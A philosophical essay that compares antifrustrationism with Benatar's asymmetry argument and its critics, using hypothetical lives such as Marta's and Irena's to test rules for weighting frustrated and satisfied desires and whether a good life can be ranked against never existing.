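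The antifrustrationist avoids this puzzle. If Tomas's only frustrated preference in the century-long life is a wish of strength 1 to avoid the pinprick, and he has no frustrated preferences in the year-long life, she values the year-long life and nonexistence at 0 and the century-long life at −1. Her ranking is consistent, but she has to accept that the year-long life is better than the century-long one.

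Benatar could reply that even a life with a little pleasure and no pain contains something bad. Draper reports his answer that a long life like this would contain tedium, which is a form of suffering, and that a short one would contain another evil, the shortening of life. The blissful year would then have a serious flaw, and never existing could be better than it. Draper objects that Benatar confuses the mere absence of something good with the presence of something bad. If Benatar were right, a life would also escape harm only if it had every pleasure it could have had. He would then be measuring each life by how far it falls short of a perfect one, much as Fehige does with his barrel, and goods would matter to the comparison only as a way of avoiding deprivation.

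Benatar could instead say that the ranking depends on which outcomes we compare, so that pleasure counts when we compare two lives but not when we compare a life with no life. In discussing another critic, he suggests that weighing benefits against harms may be reasonable within a life but not when we decide whether to create one. This reply would avoid the puzzle, but he would have to give up the idea that the three outcomes have fixed places on a single scale.

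### How large the harm is

Benatar separates his verdict on the pinprick life from the question of how awful life is. The asymmetry is supposed to show that existence is always a harm, but he says it does not show how great a harm it is. He has a second argument for that, which Sullivan-Bissett, in *Better to Return Whence We Came*, calls the argument from the appalling quality of our lives.

Benatar begins with evidence that people misjudge their own lives. They remember pleasant things more readily than unpleasant ones, they adapt to misfortune, and they compare themselves with other people, so they overlook evils that everyone shares. He then lists what he thinks they overlook, from hunger and fatigue to chronic pain. He cites a report that more than 116 million Americans have pain lasting for weeks or years.

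Trisel (2012), in *How Best to Prevent Future Persons From Suffering*, disputes this second argument but not the first. He points out that many of the psychological studies used students as subjects, and that about 94 per cent of children are born without a serious birth defect. Benatar replies that some of the studies included other groups, such as children and mill workers, and that birth defects are only a few of the thousands of terrible things that can happen to a person.

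Landau (2021), in *Benatar on the Badness of All Human Lives*, also sets the asymmetry aside. He argues that even if each unit of bad counts for more than each unit of good, a life with a great deal of good and very little bad is still good overall. Tomas's life is like that. Even if Landau is right about the quality of life, Benatar would still rank never existing above Tomas's life, because a good balance within a life gives it no advantage over never existing in Benatar's table.

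One part of that dispute does matter to antifrustrationism. According to Landau, Benatar also argues that people have more unfulfilled desires than fulfilled ones. Landau replies with the example of Thomas Edison, who is said to have failed more than nine thousand times before developing a working battery. Each failure presumably frustrated a wish that that trial would succeed, but it would be odd to conclude that the project ruined Edison's life, since he achieved the goal that mattered to him.

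An antifrustrationist cannot make Landau's reply in the same form, because on her view the eventual success adds nothing to offset the failures. If all nine thousand wishes count, the project was a disaster for Edison. She can avoid this conclusion by counting only what he wanted for its own sake. He wanted each trial to succeed only as a means to having a battery, so the failed trials don't count and the project did him no harm. Which preferences count matters little for Tomas's pinprick, but enormously for how bad an ordinary life looks on Fehige's view.

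### Starting a life and continuing one

Benatar holds that a life can be worth continuing even though it was not worth starting. On his view, even if it would have been better for Tomas never to exist, it does not follow that Tomas should be glad to die young.

The fourth claim explains why. Nobody misses Tomas's pleasures if he never exists, but if he dies at forty, he is deprived of sixty years of bliss, so the absence of that pleasure is bad. Klampfer (2024), in *Miserable, Meaningless Lives and Unwelcome Deaths*, quotes a second reason from Benatar's later book *The Human Predicament* (2017), that death is bad because it annihilates the person who dies, even when it deprives her of no future good.

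Klampfer grants that a life not worth starting may be worth continuing, but argues that Benatar overstates how bad death is. If life is as bad as Benatar claims, the future may hold little good to lose by dying, so most of death's badness would have to come from annihilation itself. This objection depends on the argument about the quality of life, so it does not arise for Tomas, whose remaining years are almost entirely good.

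Antifrustrationism also separates the two questions, but it does so through people's desires. Suppose that at fifty Marta has satisfied half of her thousand desires. She already has the other 500, each of strength 10, but they are unsatisfied, as is her wish to see a kingfisher. If she dies now, the value of her life is −(500 × 10 + 1) = −5,001. If she lives to a hundred, it is −1. Continuing is better for her by 5,000, although starting was worse than not starting by 1. *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* makes the same distinction about happy children. Someone can agree that it is better for them to continue living than to have their interests thwarted, while denying that it was better to create those interests.

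The two explanations lead to different conclusions when a person's wishes and her prospects do not match. Henrik, a hypothetical man of ninety, has only one remaining wish, which is to see his roses flower again, and it has strength 2. If he lives for another five years, he will see them flower and will also form a hundred new desires. He will satisfy nearly all of these, but the frustrated ones will have a combined strength of 5. On the antifrustrationist formula, dying now adds −2 to the value of his life and living on adds −5, so living on is worse for him. Benatar can say that five more enjoyable years would be good for Henrik and that death would deprive him of them.

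The antifrustrationist has an answer for most people, since most people want very much to go on living. If Henrik wants this with strength 20, dying now adds −22 and living on still adds −5. But this answer depends on his wanting to live, and a baby has no plans for adult life and may have hardly any preferences about the future. Benatar can explain why a baby's death is bad by the pleasures it loses, while an antifrustrationist has to appeal to preferences the baby already has, or to other people's.

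Thaddeus Metz proposes that people may create a life if and only if it would be worth continuing, so the same standard applies to starting a life and continuing one. He offers this as a simpler explanation of our duties in procreation. Benatar replies that the principle merely restates the judgement that we must avoid creating miserable people and need not create happy ones. The reply has some force, but Metz's principle could be true even if it explains nothing, and it would permit the creation of both Tomas and Marta. Fehige could accept this principle about what is permitted without giving up antifrustrationism, which is a doctrine about value.

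Draper thinks the distinction does not make Benatar's view easier to believe. She adapts an example of Parfit's in which Adam and Eve are the only people and both have blissful lives. On Benatar's view, adding people with even more blissful lives would make things worse if those lives contained some pain. Draper finds this no easier to accept when told that the new lives would be worth continuing. The same objection applies to Fehige if each new person had a frustrated preference and the new people did not relieve anyone else's frustrated preferences.

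### Objections to the asymmetry

Ben Bradley argues that the four claims are inconsistent. As Draper presents it, Bradley's argument depends on what "good" means. If a good thing is one that is better than its absence, the claim that pleasure is good implies that its absence is worse, which contradicts the fourth claim. If a good thing is one that is better than something indifferent, the absence of pleasure is still worse, because absent pleasure that is neither good nor bad must be indifferent, and present pleasure is better than that.

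Benatar answers the first version by saying he has always accepted that pleasure is better than its absence when the absence deprives someone. The second version is harder for him, since he agrees that absent pleasure is neutral in itself. He can say that pleasure is good for those who exist without making a world with them better than a world without them. But pain is likewise bad for those who exist, and he holds that it does make a world with them worse. He has to rely on the four judgements about procreation to justify this difference. Bradley's objection does not apply to Fehige, who holds that a satisfied preference is not better than an absent one in any sense.

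Other critics look for a different explanation of the four judgements. Harman (2009), in a passage that Draper quotes, proposes that we have strong reasons not to cause suffering and much weaker reasons to cause good experiences. That would explain why creating a miserable child seems so much worse than failing to create a happy one. Draper doubts that we have even a weak reason to create happy people. She adds that we have more reason to give an existing person decades of happiness than to create somebody who will be happy for as long. Both choices confer a benefit, so a difference between harms and benefits cannot explain why we have more reason to make the first.

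Harman's proposal is modest, but it threatens the no-gain claim more than it first appears to. If good experiences give us a weak reason to create a life because they make it slightly better than nothing, satisfied desires might do the same. In Marta's case, even a tiny value for each satisfied desire was enough to make her life a gain. An antifrustrationist can still cite Mary's craving for spinach as evidence from a case that doesn't involve procreation.

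David Boonin imagines a Lucky Couple who could conceive a child who would experience a million units of pleasure and only a hundred of pain. To show that they may have the child, he replaces Benatar's asymmetry with two principles. According to the Relational Symmetry Principle, absent pain is better than present pain, and absent pleasure worse than present pleasure, whenever that serves a person's interests. These include the potential interests of someone who exists in only one outcome. According to the Actual Persons Principle, it is wrong, other things equal, to make a choice that results in an actual person for whom the choice made things worse. Having a miserable child violates this principle, but declining to have the Lucky Child does not, because no actual person is then worse off.

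Benatar complains that the phrase about potential interests lets readers read into it whatever they already believe about which lives are worth starting. This is a good objection if Boonin is trying to prove that the Lucky Child gains by existing. It matters less if he is only trying to show that our duties could be asymmetrical while values are symmetrical. Benatar concedes that the two principles explain the judgement about duties.

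Benatar has a better reply about the other three judgements, which concern reasons, regret and sadness. On Boonin's symmetrical account of value, an uninhabited island is worse without happy people than with them, so we would have grounds to regret their absence even if nobody acted wrongly. Benatar also asks why we should adopt a principle against making things worse for actual people rather than a principle of making things better for them, which would require the Lucky Couple to have the child.

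Boonin's principles offer little help against Fehige. They might explain why we need not create happy people, but not the case of Mary, who exists whether or not her neighbour gives her the drug.

Rivka Weinberg suggests that the judgements about procreation follow from the fact that only those who exist at some time have interests. If we create a miserable child, we set back somebody's interests, but if we fail to create a happy child, we set back nobody's. Benatar replies that she considers only what happens when we fail in each supposed duty. When we succeed, avoiding the miserable child benefits nobody who exists, while creating the happy child does benefit somebody. His reply also means that Fehige cannot establish that Marta's satisfied desires add nothing merely by observing that nobody would have missed them.

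Draper's own objection is unusual because she accepts all four of Benatar's claims and disputes only the step from them to his verdict. She thinks pleasure has value only if the person exists at some time, whereas pain is bad unconditionally. The standards for comparing Tomas's life with his never existing therefore depend on whether he ever exists. His bliss far outweighs the pinprick by the standards that apply if he exists. By those that apply if he never exists, the bliss has no value and the pinprick is still bad.

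Benatar's verdict follows if we use only the standards that both outcomes share. Draper sees no reason to ignore the rest, and argues that when the two sets of standards give different results, neither outcome is better. Her approach explains the four judgements as well as Benatar's does, without implying that a person with an excellent life would have been better off never existing. Benatar needs a further argument for leaving Tomas's pleasure out of the comparison, and the judgements about procreation do not provide one.

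An antifrustrationist, however, gives Marta's satisfied desires no positive value even if she exists, so her life has a value of −1 by both sets of standards. On Draper's own method, never existing would then be better.

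## The same life when desires are weighted by strength

Marta's desire to see a kingfisher had strength 1, and each of her thousand other desires had strength 10. The figure of −1 already gives the kingfisher desire a tenth of the weight of her wish to be a nurse. The verdict on her life therefore doesn't come from taking a whim too seriously, and weighting her desires by strength doesn't correct it.

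In other theories of well-being, weights do help with cases like hers. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, reject theories that merely count satisfied desires or go by the percentage satisfied. Someone who gets a good job but no bicycle is better off than if she had got the bicycle but no job, although she satisfies the same number and percentage of her desires either way. If her desire for the job has a strength of 50 and her desire for the bicycle a strength of 1, then on the symmetric view, having only the job is worth +49 and having only the bicycle −49. Without weights, both would be worth 0. On antifrustrationism, the same weights give −1 and −50, so the job is still far better to have than the bicycle, but neither outcome is above zero.

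This holds for any positive weights. If *w* is the weight of a preference, however we arrive at it, then V = −Σ wᵢfᵢ. Each degree of frustration is zero or more, so V can never be positive, and a single preference frustrated to any degree makes it negative. In Marta's case every term but one is zero, so V = −*w*, where *w* is the weight of her kingfisher wish. If we cut that weight to a millionth, her life comes to −0.000001. Reaching 0 would require a weight of zero, which means not counting the wish. Rising above 0 would require a negative weight, which would make missing the kingfisher good for her. Raising the strength of her other desires from 10 to ten million changes nothing, because the formula multiplies each of them by zero.

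Peter Singer gave up his moral ledger over this point. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, reports that in the second edition of *Practical Ethics* (1993) Singer noticed that even the best-off person leaves a small debit. The ledger therefore implies that it would have been better if none of us had been born. Singer found that absurd even though the debit was small.

### What the weights are good for

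Weights matter a great deal when we compare lives that contain frustrated desires. Irena has the same 1,001 desires as Marta and does see a kingfisher, but 500 of her strong desires are frustrated. For example, she never becomes a nurse, and her marriage ends after a year. Her life comes to −(500 × 10) = −5,000, compared with −1 for Marta's.

Simply counting frustrated desires would also rank Marta above Irena, but it can give the wrong ranking when the person with more frustrated desires has weaker ones. It would rank a man with twenty unmet whims of strength 1 as worse off than a woman with three unmet desires of strength 10. With weights, his life comes to −20 and hers to −30. Strength also matters for gambles. Suppose somebody had to choose between creating a person whose life would certainly be like Marta's and creating one who would have a perfect life with a one-in-a-thousand risk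 of a life like Irena's. The expected values would be −1 and −5, so an antifrustrationist who goes by expected value should choose the certain small loss.

On what Mathison calls the privation view of desires, satisfied desires are good and unsatisfied ones merely fail to be good. His example is Ryan, who wants to write a novel, stay married and be healthy, and gets none of it. The privation view puts Ryan at zero, however many more of his desires go unsatisfied. It can rank good lives but cannot distinguish a bad life from an empty one. Antifrustrationism has the reverse problem, because it can rank bad lives but gives a good life the same value as an empty one. Mathison thinks both views are unacceptable because a theory of well-being has to allow for goods, bads and a neutral middle. An antifrustrationist will answer that the existence of such goods is the point in dispute. Still, ranking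 lives more finely below zero does not give the theory a way to rank any above it.

Weights can cause problems when a desire seems infinitely strong. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, considers a person who would turn down eternal bliss if it required one second of torture. Taken literally, this preference is infinitely strong. Tomasik would treat it as extremely strong but finite, so that one person's refusal does not outweigh everybody else's preferences. An antifrustrationist has another reason to agree. If frustrating the preference even briefly contributes minus infinity, a life with one second of torture is exactly as bad as a life with a year of it, and we lose the ranking of bad lives, which was the main benefit of having weights.

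### Five rules for one life

Adding up strengths is one way of using them. The table applies five rules to Marta and Irena. The share rule divides the strength of the unmet desires by the strength of all the desires, so its figures run from 0 to −1 and are not in the same units as the other rules' figures.

| Rule | Marta | Irena | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum the strengths of unmet desires | −1 | −5,000 | One trifle puts a rich century below never existing |
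| Ignore desires with a strength below 2 | 0 | −5,000 | Any number of small unmet wishes counts for nothing |
| Take the unmet share of total strength | −1/10,001 | About −1/2 | Extra satisfied desires improve an imperfect life |
| Credit satisfied desires at 1 per cent | +99 | −4,949.99 | Antifrustrationism is false |
| Symmetric sum | +9,999 | +1 | Antifrustrationism is false, and induced cravings bring large benefits |

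Someone who thinks the kingfisher is too trivial to count could ignore all desires below a certain strength, but this threshold would also exclude weak desires that are frustrated every day for decades. Suppose a man spends sixty years in an institution where the staff refuse him one small thing each day, such as a window seat or a second cup of tea. He has 21,900 unmet wishes of strength 1. Under the threshold his life comes to 0, the same as a perfect life, while the life of a woman whose only unmet wish had a strength of 2 comes to −2. A defender can say that anyone treated this way soon forms a strong desire to be listened to, which passes the threshold. That is plausible for most people, but then the rule gives the right answer only because the man has acquired a further desire. If he is too meek to form it, his life still comes to 0.

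Tomasik faces a similar choice when he asks whose preferences count. He is willing to give a thermostat's "preference" for a certain temperature an extremely tiny weight, but he would still rather thwart ten million thermostats than let one mouse shiver for thirty seconds. He notes that we could instead require a minimum of complexity before an agent's preferences count. Both policies put the mouse ahead of ten million thermostats, but they differ at some much larger number, when the tiny weights add up to more than the mouse's. For a life with a single flaw, like Marta's, they differ immediately, because even a tiny weight leaves her below zero and only a weight of zero brings her up to zero.

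A better threshold would apply to the whole life. Suppose only frustration beyond the first 50 units counts. Marta still comes to 0, and the man in the institution comes to −21,850. But then a further small frustration does no harm to anyone whose total stays within 50, so Marta would gain nothing by going down to the river to look. That contradicts the half of antifrustrationism on which a frustrated preference is worse than none. A threshold of 50 would also make little difference to most people's totals. To bring Irena to zero, we would have to raise it to 5,000 and treat a failed marriage and a lost vocation as though they did her no harm.

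Summing strengths gives Marta the same score as the creature that lived for one afternoon and missed the one thing it wanted. The share rule gives the creature −1 and Marta −1/10,001, which seems much closer to the truth about how well each of them did. The rule also avoids Greaves and Lederman's complaint about percentages, because it gives a job more weight than a bicycle.

But the share rule conflicts with both halves of antifrustrationism. Like an average, it gives a life a better score when satisfied desires are added, so one more of strength 10 would move Marta from −1/10,001 to −1/10,011. The effect is larger for Irena. If a neighbour gave her cravings for spinach with a combined strength of 10,000 and then satisfied them all, her score would go from about −1/2 to about −1/4, even though her marriage and her vocation would still be lost. The rule also conflicts with the claim that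 an extra frustrated desire makes things worse, in the case of somebody who gets nothing she wants. Mathison compares a person whose only desire is to run a four-minute mile, and who fails, with one who also wants children just as much and fails at both. The share rule gives both of them −1.

Mathison also objects that judging lives by the share of desires satisfied ranks someone whose only desire is for Jell-O, and who gets it, above people who achieve a great deal and miss a little. An antifrustrationist can't use this objection, because she herself ranks the Jell-O eater above Marta, and by a wider margin.

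The last two rules put Marta above zero by giving up the claim that satisfied preferences add nothing. Even a credit of 1 per cent would mean that Mary gains a little from her induced and satisfied craving for spinach, so it is a bigger concession than it may look. The rule also gives much gloomier results than Marta's +99 suggests, because a frustrated desire still counts for a hundred times as much as a satisfied desire of the same strength. If ten of her thousand strong desires had failed as well, her credit would have been 99 and her debit 101, for a total of −2, and she would have been better off never existing despite getting 99 per cent of what she most wanted. So somebody can reject the no-gain claim because of Marta and still believe that nearly every actual life is a loss.

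The symmetric sum is the most familiar of the five rules, and Mathison quotes a version of it from Derek Parfit. Heathwood reports in his survey *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that most or all defenders of such theories count strength for both satisfied and frustrated desires. In the table, Irena loses half of what she most wanted and still comes to +1, a slight gain over never existing. Some people will find that too favourable and might prefer a rule somewhere between the symmetric sum and the 1 per cent credit, but any such rule would still count some lives as gains.

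### A preference about the whole life

An antifrustrationist who is unhappy with −1 might keep the weights and reconsider which desires belong in the sum. Every term is zero or negative, so leaving some out can raise the total no higher than zero.

One proposal is to consider what the person thinks of her life as a whole instead of counting single wishes. Greaves and Lederman describe a simple theory of this kind, on which one state of affairs is better for somebody than another exactly when she prefers it, all things considered. The theory uses her ranking of complete situations, such as having a job without a bicycle, rather than separate desires for a job and a bicycle. Suppose that at ninety-nine Marta looks back and says she would not ask for a different life. If that is the only preference that counts, the kingfisher is no longer a separate item, and her life comes to 0 because the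 preference is satisfied.

Marta reaches zero only if her preference is for a life that is good enough. She would presumably still rank the same life with a kingfisher in it a little higher. If a person's preference is frustrated whenever she ranks some other possible life above her own, Marta is below zero again, and so is almost everybody, because people can nearly always imagine an improvement.

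A pass mark set by Marta herself would depend on what she has learned to expect. Irena may have grown up among people who expected nothing, and may think that half of what she hoped for is plenty. Her life would then come to 0 as well, and 500 serious frustrations would not count. Greaves and Lederman say that a preference theorist should consult the preferences a person would have if she were rational and fully informed, which might disqualify Irena's contentment. But full information would also acquaint Marta with many lives better than hers. Some creatures, moreover, have no view of their lives as wholes. Tomasik imagines a universe containing only a mouse in pain. The mouse doesn't think "I wish this pain would stop", but he argues that its preference is real even though it can't express it. If only whole-life preferences counted, the mouse would be at 0. The proposal therefore needs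 another rule for animals and infants, presumably one that counts their single wishes after all.

Marta might go further and say that she prefers her life to never having existed. On the simple theory that Greaves and Lederman describe, her life would then be better for her than never existing. Tomasik reasons similarly about shorter periods. When people say they are glad to be alive rather than temporarily unconscious, he thinks we should generally believe them and assume that their lives are above zero, at least at that moment.

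An antifrustrationist will treat this gladness as one more satisfied preference. Marta has that preference because she exists, and satisfying it adds nothing, so the total stays at 0. People who are awake already have plans for the afternoon, and being unconscious would frustrate those plans. This explains why they would rather be awake, even if their lives are not above zero.

The explanation is consistent, but anyone drawn to preferences out of respect for people's own judgement has a reason to object to it. Marta has thought about her life, knows about the kingfisher, and ranks her existence above the alternative. The antifrustrationist tells her that this ranking is no evidence of a gain. The antifrustrationist may be right, but is no longer letting Marta decide what is good for her.

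### Desires and aversions

In another proposal, Mathison argues that wanting a thing differs from being averse to its absence, and that a person is worse off only when something she is averse to happens. He imagines going for a hike and hoping to see a moose. If no moose appears, the hike could have gone better, but nothing bad has happened to him. He is also averse to meeting a bear, so meeting one would be bad. The two attitudes also involve different feelings. When a friend arrives on time, we are relieved if we dreaded his being late, but pleased if we were hoping he would be punctual.

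Mathison, like other writers on the subject, calls an aversion "satisfied" when the disliked thing happens. But the person then gets what she was trying to avoid, so it is less confusing to call the aversion frustrated.

The total for Marta's life depends on her attitude to not seeing the bird. If she thought a kingfisher would be lovely to see but never minded not seeing one, no aversion is frustrated and her life comes to 0. If she dreaded dying without having seen one, and the dread had a strength of 1, her life comes to −1 as before. This can apply even if she never felt anything. Mathison suggests that, under theories that don't require experience, we can consider how a person would respond on finding out what had happened.

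The account does well with ambitions that are unlikely to succeed. Mathison describes two equally good scientists, Richard and Susan, who differ only in that Susan would love to win this year's Nobel Prize and would not be troubled by losing. If unmet desires are bad, her friends ought to commiserate with her for wanting it. If the desire has a strength of 10 and a 1 per cent chance of success, its expected value is 0.1 − 9.9 = −9.8 on the symmetric view and −9.9 on antifrustrationism. On antifrustrationism, even a certainty of winning would only raise it to 0. Mathison takes the natural response, wishing Susan luck, as evidence that not every unmet desire does harm.

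Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, thinks that cases like this prove less than they seem to. He compares two people on a grey day, one who wants sunshine and one who doesn't care. Wanting the sun and not getting it seems worse than being indifferent. Since indifference is neutral, the unmet desire must involve something bad. This is very close to the antifrustrationist's premise that a frustrated preference is worse than none, and it is one of the better arguments for that premise. But Heathwood tentatively concludes that the bad thing is a frustrated aversion. That would fit the example if people who want sunshine usually also dislike the grey.

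He considers two other possibilities. The first is that unmet desires and frustrated aversions are both bad, which leaves Marta at −1 at best. Heathwood points out that this mixed view fits better than the aversion account with the thought that adding failed desires to a life makes it worse. The second is that wanting something and being averse to its absence are the same attitude. Marta's desire to see a kingfisher would then also be an aversion to a life without them, and her life would again come to −1.

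The aversion account fits poorly with antifrustrationism for a deeper reason. Its defenders start by assuming that getting what we want is good for us, then ask what the corresponding bad is. *What Should the Desire Theorist Say About Ill-Being?* likewise argues that people who hold that getting what you want is good should not infer that not getting it is bad. On Mathison's own theory, Marta's life is therefore worth +10,000 if she never minded about the bird. It is worth 0 only if we combine the aversion account with the claim that satisfied desires add nothing.

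In that combination, a desire without a matching aversion doesn't count, so satisfying it does no good and frustrating it does no harm. If Marta had wanted all 1,001 things the way a hiker wants to see a moose, her life would come to 0 whether she got all of them or none. Ordinary antifrustrationism never has this result, because it always favours satisfying an existing desire over frustrating it. A defender can reply that few important desires are like the hope of seeing a moose. As an example of a serious desire, Mathison describes Hannah, who badly wants children and learns that she can't conceive, and he thinks she suffers a real loss. Marta would surely have hated to lose her husband, so her desire to grow old with him has a matching aversion.

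That reply makes the account sensible again, but it also limits how many lives the account can value at zero. People are averse to pain, bereavement and humiliation, and nearly everyone experiences some of these. The aversion account avoids counting Marta's life as a net loss because her one frustration was so light-hearted. Like the threshold and the whole-life preference, it makes the net-loss claim false but not the no-gain claim.

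### Measuring strength and counting desires

The strengths in Marta's case are stipulated. A real person's would have to be inferred from evidence such as behaviour and feelings, which can conflict. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes merely behavioural wanting from genuine attraction. If Marta lived an hour from a river full of kingfishers and never took the bus, her behaviour would suggest that her desire to see one had almost no strength, though the thought of the bird may have delighted her. In his survey chapter, Heathwood adds that desire theorists disagree about whether the length of time a person holds a desire matters directly. If we multiplied strength by years, and Marta had wanted to see a kingfisher since she was ten, her −1 would become −90. The total would still be negative, and her other desires would still contribute nothing.

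We can measure the strength of desires more exactly by using gambles. Suppose Marta, at twenty, can choose between certainly seeing a kingfisher and a one-in-ten chance of learning Portuguese. If she doesn't mind which she gets, she wants to learn Portuguese ten times as much as she wants to see the kingfisher. With enough such choices, we could place all her desires on one scale. Greaves and Lederman think this is arguably a workable way to compare the sizes of benefits within a single life, though they note that the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark, among others, have contested inferring how much good is at stake from how people gamble.

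But even a perfect measurement of this kind would leave the zero point open. Choices between gambles show how large one difference in value is compared with another, and these ratios stay the same if we add a constant to every outcome's value or multiply all the values by the same positive number. For a fixed set of desires, such as Ana's, we can convert one main rival view's values into the other's by these two operations. An antifrustrationist and a defender of the symmetric view could therefore agree on the strength of all her desires and predict every choice she makes between gambles on them, while one puts her life at −1 and the other at +9,999. We could try to set the zero point by including never having existed among the possible outcomes of the gambles. But Ana's choice would then express a preference about her whole life, which the antifrustrationist would treat as described earlier.

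Comparing two people is harder still. Greaves and Lederman explain that a preference theory gives each person a separate ranking of situations, with no obvious way to line up one person's ranking with another's. A well-known proposal appeals to preferences about being one person, with her tastes and circumstances, rather than another, with his. They argue that it fails because it either overrides people's preferences about their own lives, leaves a great many comparisons undecided, or takes on other odd commitments. The main advantage of weights was that they could rank Irena's life as 5,000 times as bad as Marta's, which critics would find sensible, but that ranking needs a unit that applies to both women. The verdict that critics find absurd, that each life is below zero, hardly depends on measurement, since multiplying Irena's figures by any positive number leaves them negative.

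A threshold makes the total depend on what counts as one desire. Suppose Marta wants to see a kingfisher, a heron and an otter, each with strength 1, and sees none of them. If we sum strengths, her life comes to −3, whether we count three desires or a single desire of strength 3 to see the animals of the river. But with a threshold of 2, the three smaller desires don't count and the single larger one counts in full, so her life comes to 0 under the first description and −3 under the second. It would be odd if her welfare depended on how we describe what she wanted.

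Some desires, like Ana's wish that strangers have enough to eat, may not belong in the sum for a person's own life. Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, points out that people hold desires for somebody's sake. A parent can want a child to win an award for the child's sake or for the parent's own. Suppose Marta wanted to see a kingfisher only for the sake of her late father, who had always hoped she would. On a theory that counts only what she wants for her own sake, the wish would be left out and her life would come to 0.

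Other desires lapse. Mathison discusses a proposal by Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley about conditional desires, which are desires for one thing on condition that another holds. Someone may want a beer tonight provided that she still wants one when tonight comes. If she no longer wants one by then, the desire is cancelled, neither satisfied nor frustrated. If Marta wanted to see a kingfisher only as long as she cared about birds, and stopped caring at forty, her life comes to 0. Mathison doubts that such conditions can remove the general difficulty, because a realistic condition would have to fail in exactly the cases where the desire goes unmet, and many people go on wanting what they never get.

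Conflicts within one person make the largest difference. Tomasik compares the brain to an electorate, with some parts voting to go to sleep and others to stay up and answer a comment. If 55 per cent favour staying up and 45 per cent favour sleep, we might count two preferences, with strengths of 55 and 45, or a single preference for staying up with a strength of 10. He says the choice generally shouldn't matter much. On the symmetric view he is right, since a person who stays up gets 10 either way (55 − 45 by the first method). But on antifrustrationism, she gets −45 by the first method and 0 by the second.

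The gap does not affect what she should do, because staying up beats sleeping by 10 however we count. It affects only how her life compares with never having existed. The same problem arose on a small scale with the person who had two job offers. If we count separately throughout, a woman with many attractive options has another frustrated desire each time she chooses, and her life comes out worse than the life of someone who never had a choice.

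## A good life that cannot be ranked against never existing

Scoring Marta's life at either −1 or +9,999 puts it on the same scale as never existing. Nebel (2019), in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, explores a view on which good lives can't be placed on that scale. He suggests that a miserable life is worse for the person who has it than never existing, but that a good life is neither better nor worse for her than never existing, nor exactly as good. Philosophers usually call such a pair incommensurable. Marta would then be neither better nor worse off for having been born.

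Nebel reaches this view from two judgements close to those that Benatar cites. The first is that we have no moral reason to create a person merely because she would be happy, which is hard to explain if existing would be better for her. The second is that it would have been better, for the sake of a person whose whole life is agony, if she had never lived, which is hard to explain if lives cannot be compared with never existing. Nebel wants to show how both judgements could be true, since it is puzzling that a life can be worse than nothing if no life can be better than nothing. He does not claim to refute people who reject them.

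### Satisfied, frustrated and cancelled

Nebel starts from conditional desires, such as the desire for a beer tonight provided that one still wants it then. In an example he borrows from Jeff McMahan, someone wants to scratch his nose on condition that it itches. If it itches and he scratches it, his desire is satisfied. If it itches and he can't scratch it, perhaps because he is carrying one end of a piano, his desire is frustrated. If it never itches, his desire is cancelled. (A machine's goals can have conditions of this kind too.)

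Frustration ranks below cancellation. Other things equal, the man should prefer no itch to an itch he can't scratch. Nebel explains this by saying that the man wants the statement "if my nose itches, I scratch it" to be true. Only frustration, an itch he doesn't scratch, makes the statement false. It is true when he scratches an itch and, on the logician's reading of "if", also when he has no itch.

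Nebel wants his children to have his house if he dies next week. His desire is satisfied if he dies and they get the house, and cancelled if he survives. Either way, it is true that if he dies next week, they will have the house, so the desire gives him no reason to prefer dying and leaving it to them over surviving. He says much the same about a harmless drug, imagined by Parfit, whose only effect is to make people want more of it. Getting more is better than wanting it in vain, but arguably no better than never having wanted it. Fehige would say that the satisfied craving is exactly as good as no craving, while Nebel leaves the two unranked.

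To justify this, he assumes that one thing is better for a person than another when we ought to prefer it for her sake. He also relies on a definition that Rabinowicz (2009) defends in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*: two things are equally good only if we ought to be indifferent between them, and they are incommensurable if we may prefer either one.

An antifrustrationist should resist at this point. One way to test whether two options are equally good is to improve one slightly. If two jobs are equally good, an extra ten dollars a year makes one of them better, but if they are incommensurable it need not. Suppose the man could have either no itch or a coin and an itch that he scratches at once. He might as well take the itch and the coin, and Mary might as well accept a coin for having a craving for spinach that her neighbour then satisfies. These cases suggest that a satisfied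 desire and an absent one are equally good, as Fehige holds. Whole lives are different, because it would be strange if finding one more coin in a hundred years settled how Marta's life compares with never existing. Incommensurability is therefore more plausible for lives than for itches, although Nebel uses the itch case to explain how lives compare with never existing.

### From desires to whole lives

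Nebel extends the pattern from desires to everything that is good for a person. Friendship may be good for her only if she is capable of love, and pleasure only if she is conscious, which would explain why nobody pities a rock for having no friends. Both conditions require her to exist. If every good has a condition like this, never existing cancels all the goods. A good life satisfies these goods, which is no better than cancelling them, while a life of unbroken misery frustrates them, which is worse.

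Nebel finds support in a case about early death. An asteroid may kill everyone tomorrow, including Addie, a twenty-year-old, and Ziggy, a newly conceived embryo. If it misses, both will live to eighty. If their lives would be happy, many people judge that the asteroid would be worse for Addie, although Ziggy would lose twenty more years than she would. If their lives would be miserable, the asteroid would be better for Ziggy than for Addie, since it would spare him twenty more years. Nebel's explanation is that Ziggy does not yet meet the conditions for most of the goods in his future, so his death cancels them, while Addie's death frustrates hers.

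This is no reason to prefer Nebel's view to Fehige's. Antifrustrationism also implies that an early death is worse for Addie than for an embryo, because she has many desires that death would frustrate and an embryo has none. It also implies that escaping eighty years of frustration is better than escaping sixty.

The two views disagree about Marta's life. In the argument that her life is worse than never existing, we removed her thousand satisfied desires one at a time, and each removal left her life exactly as good as before. If one life is exactly as good as a second, and the second exactly as good as a third, the first is exactly as good as the third. The same inference fails for "neither better nor worse than". If each removal only makes Marta's life neither better nor worse, we cannot infer how the life at the start compares with the one at the end.

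Nebel's view also weakens one of the best arguments against the no-gain claim. The argument is that a perfect century is better than never existing because it is better than a perfect year, and a perfect year is no worse than never existing. This conclusion follows only if the year is at least as good as never existing. Nebel can deny that and leave both lives unranked against never existing, while still ranking the century above the year.

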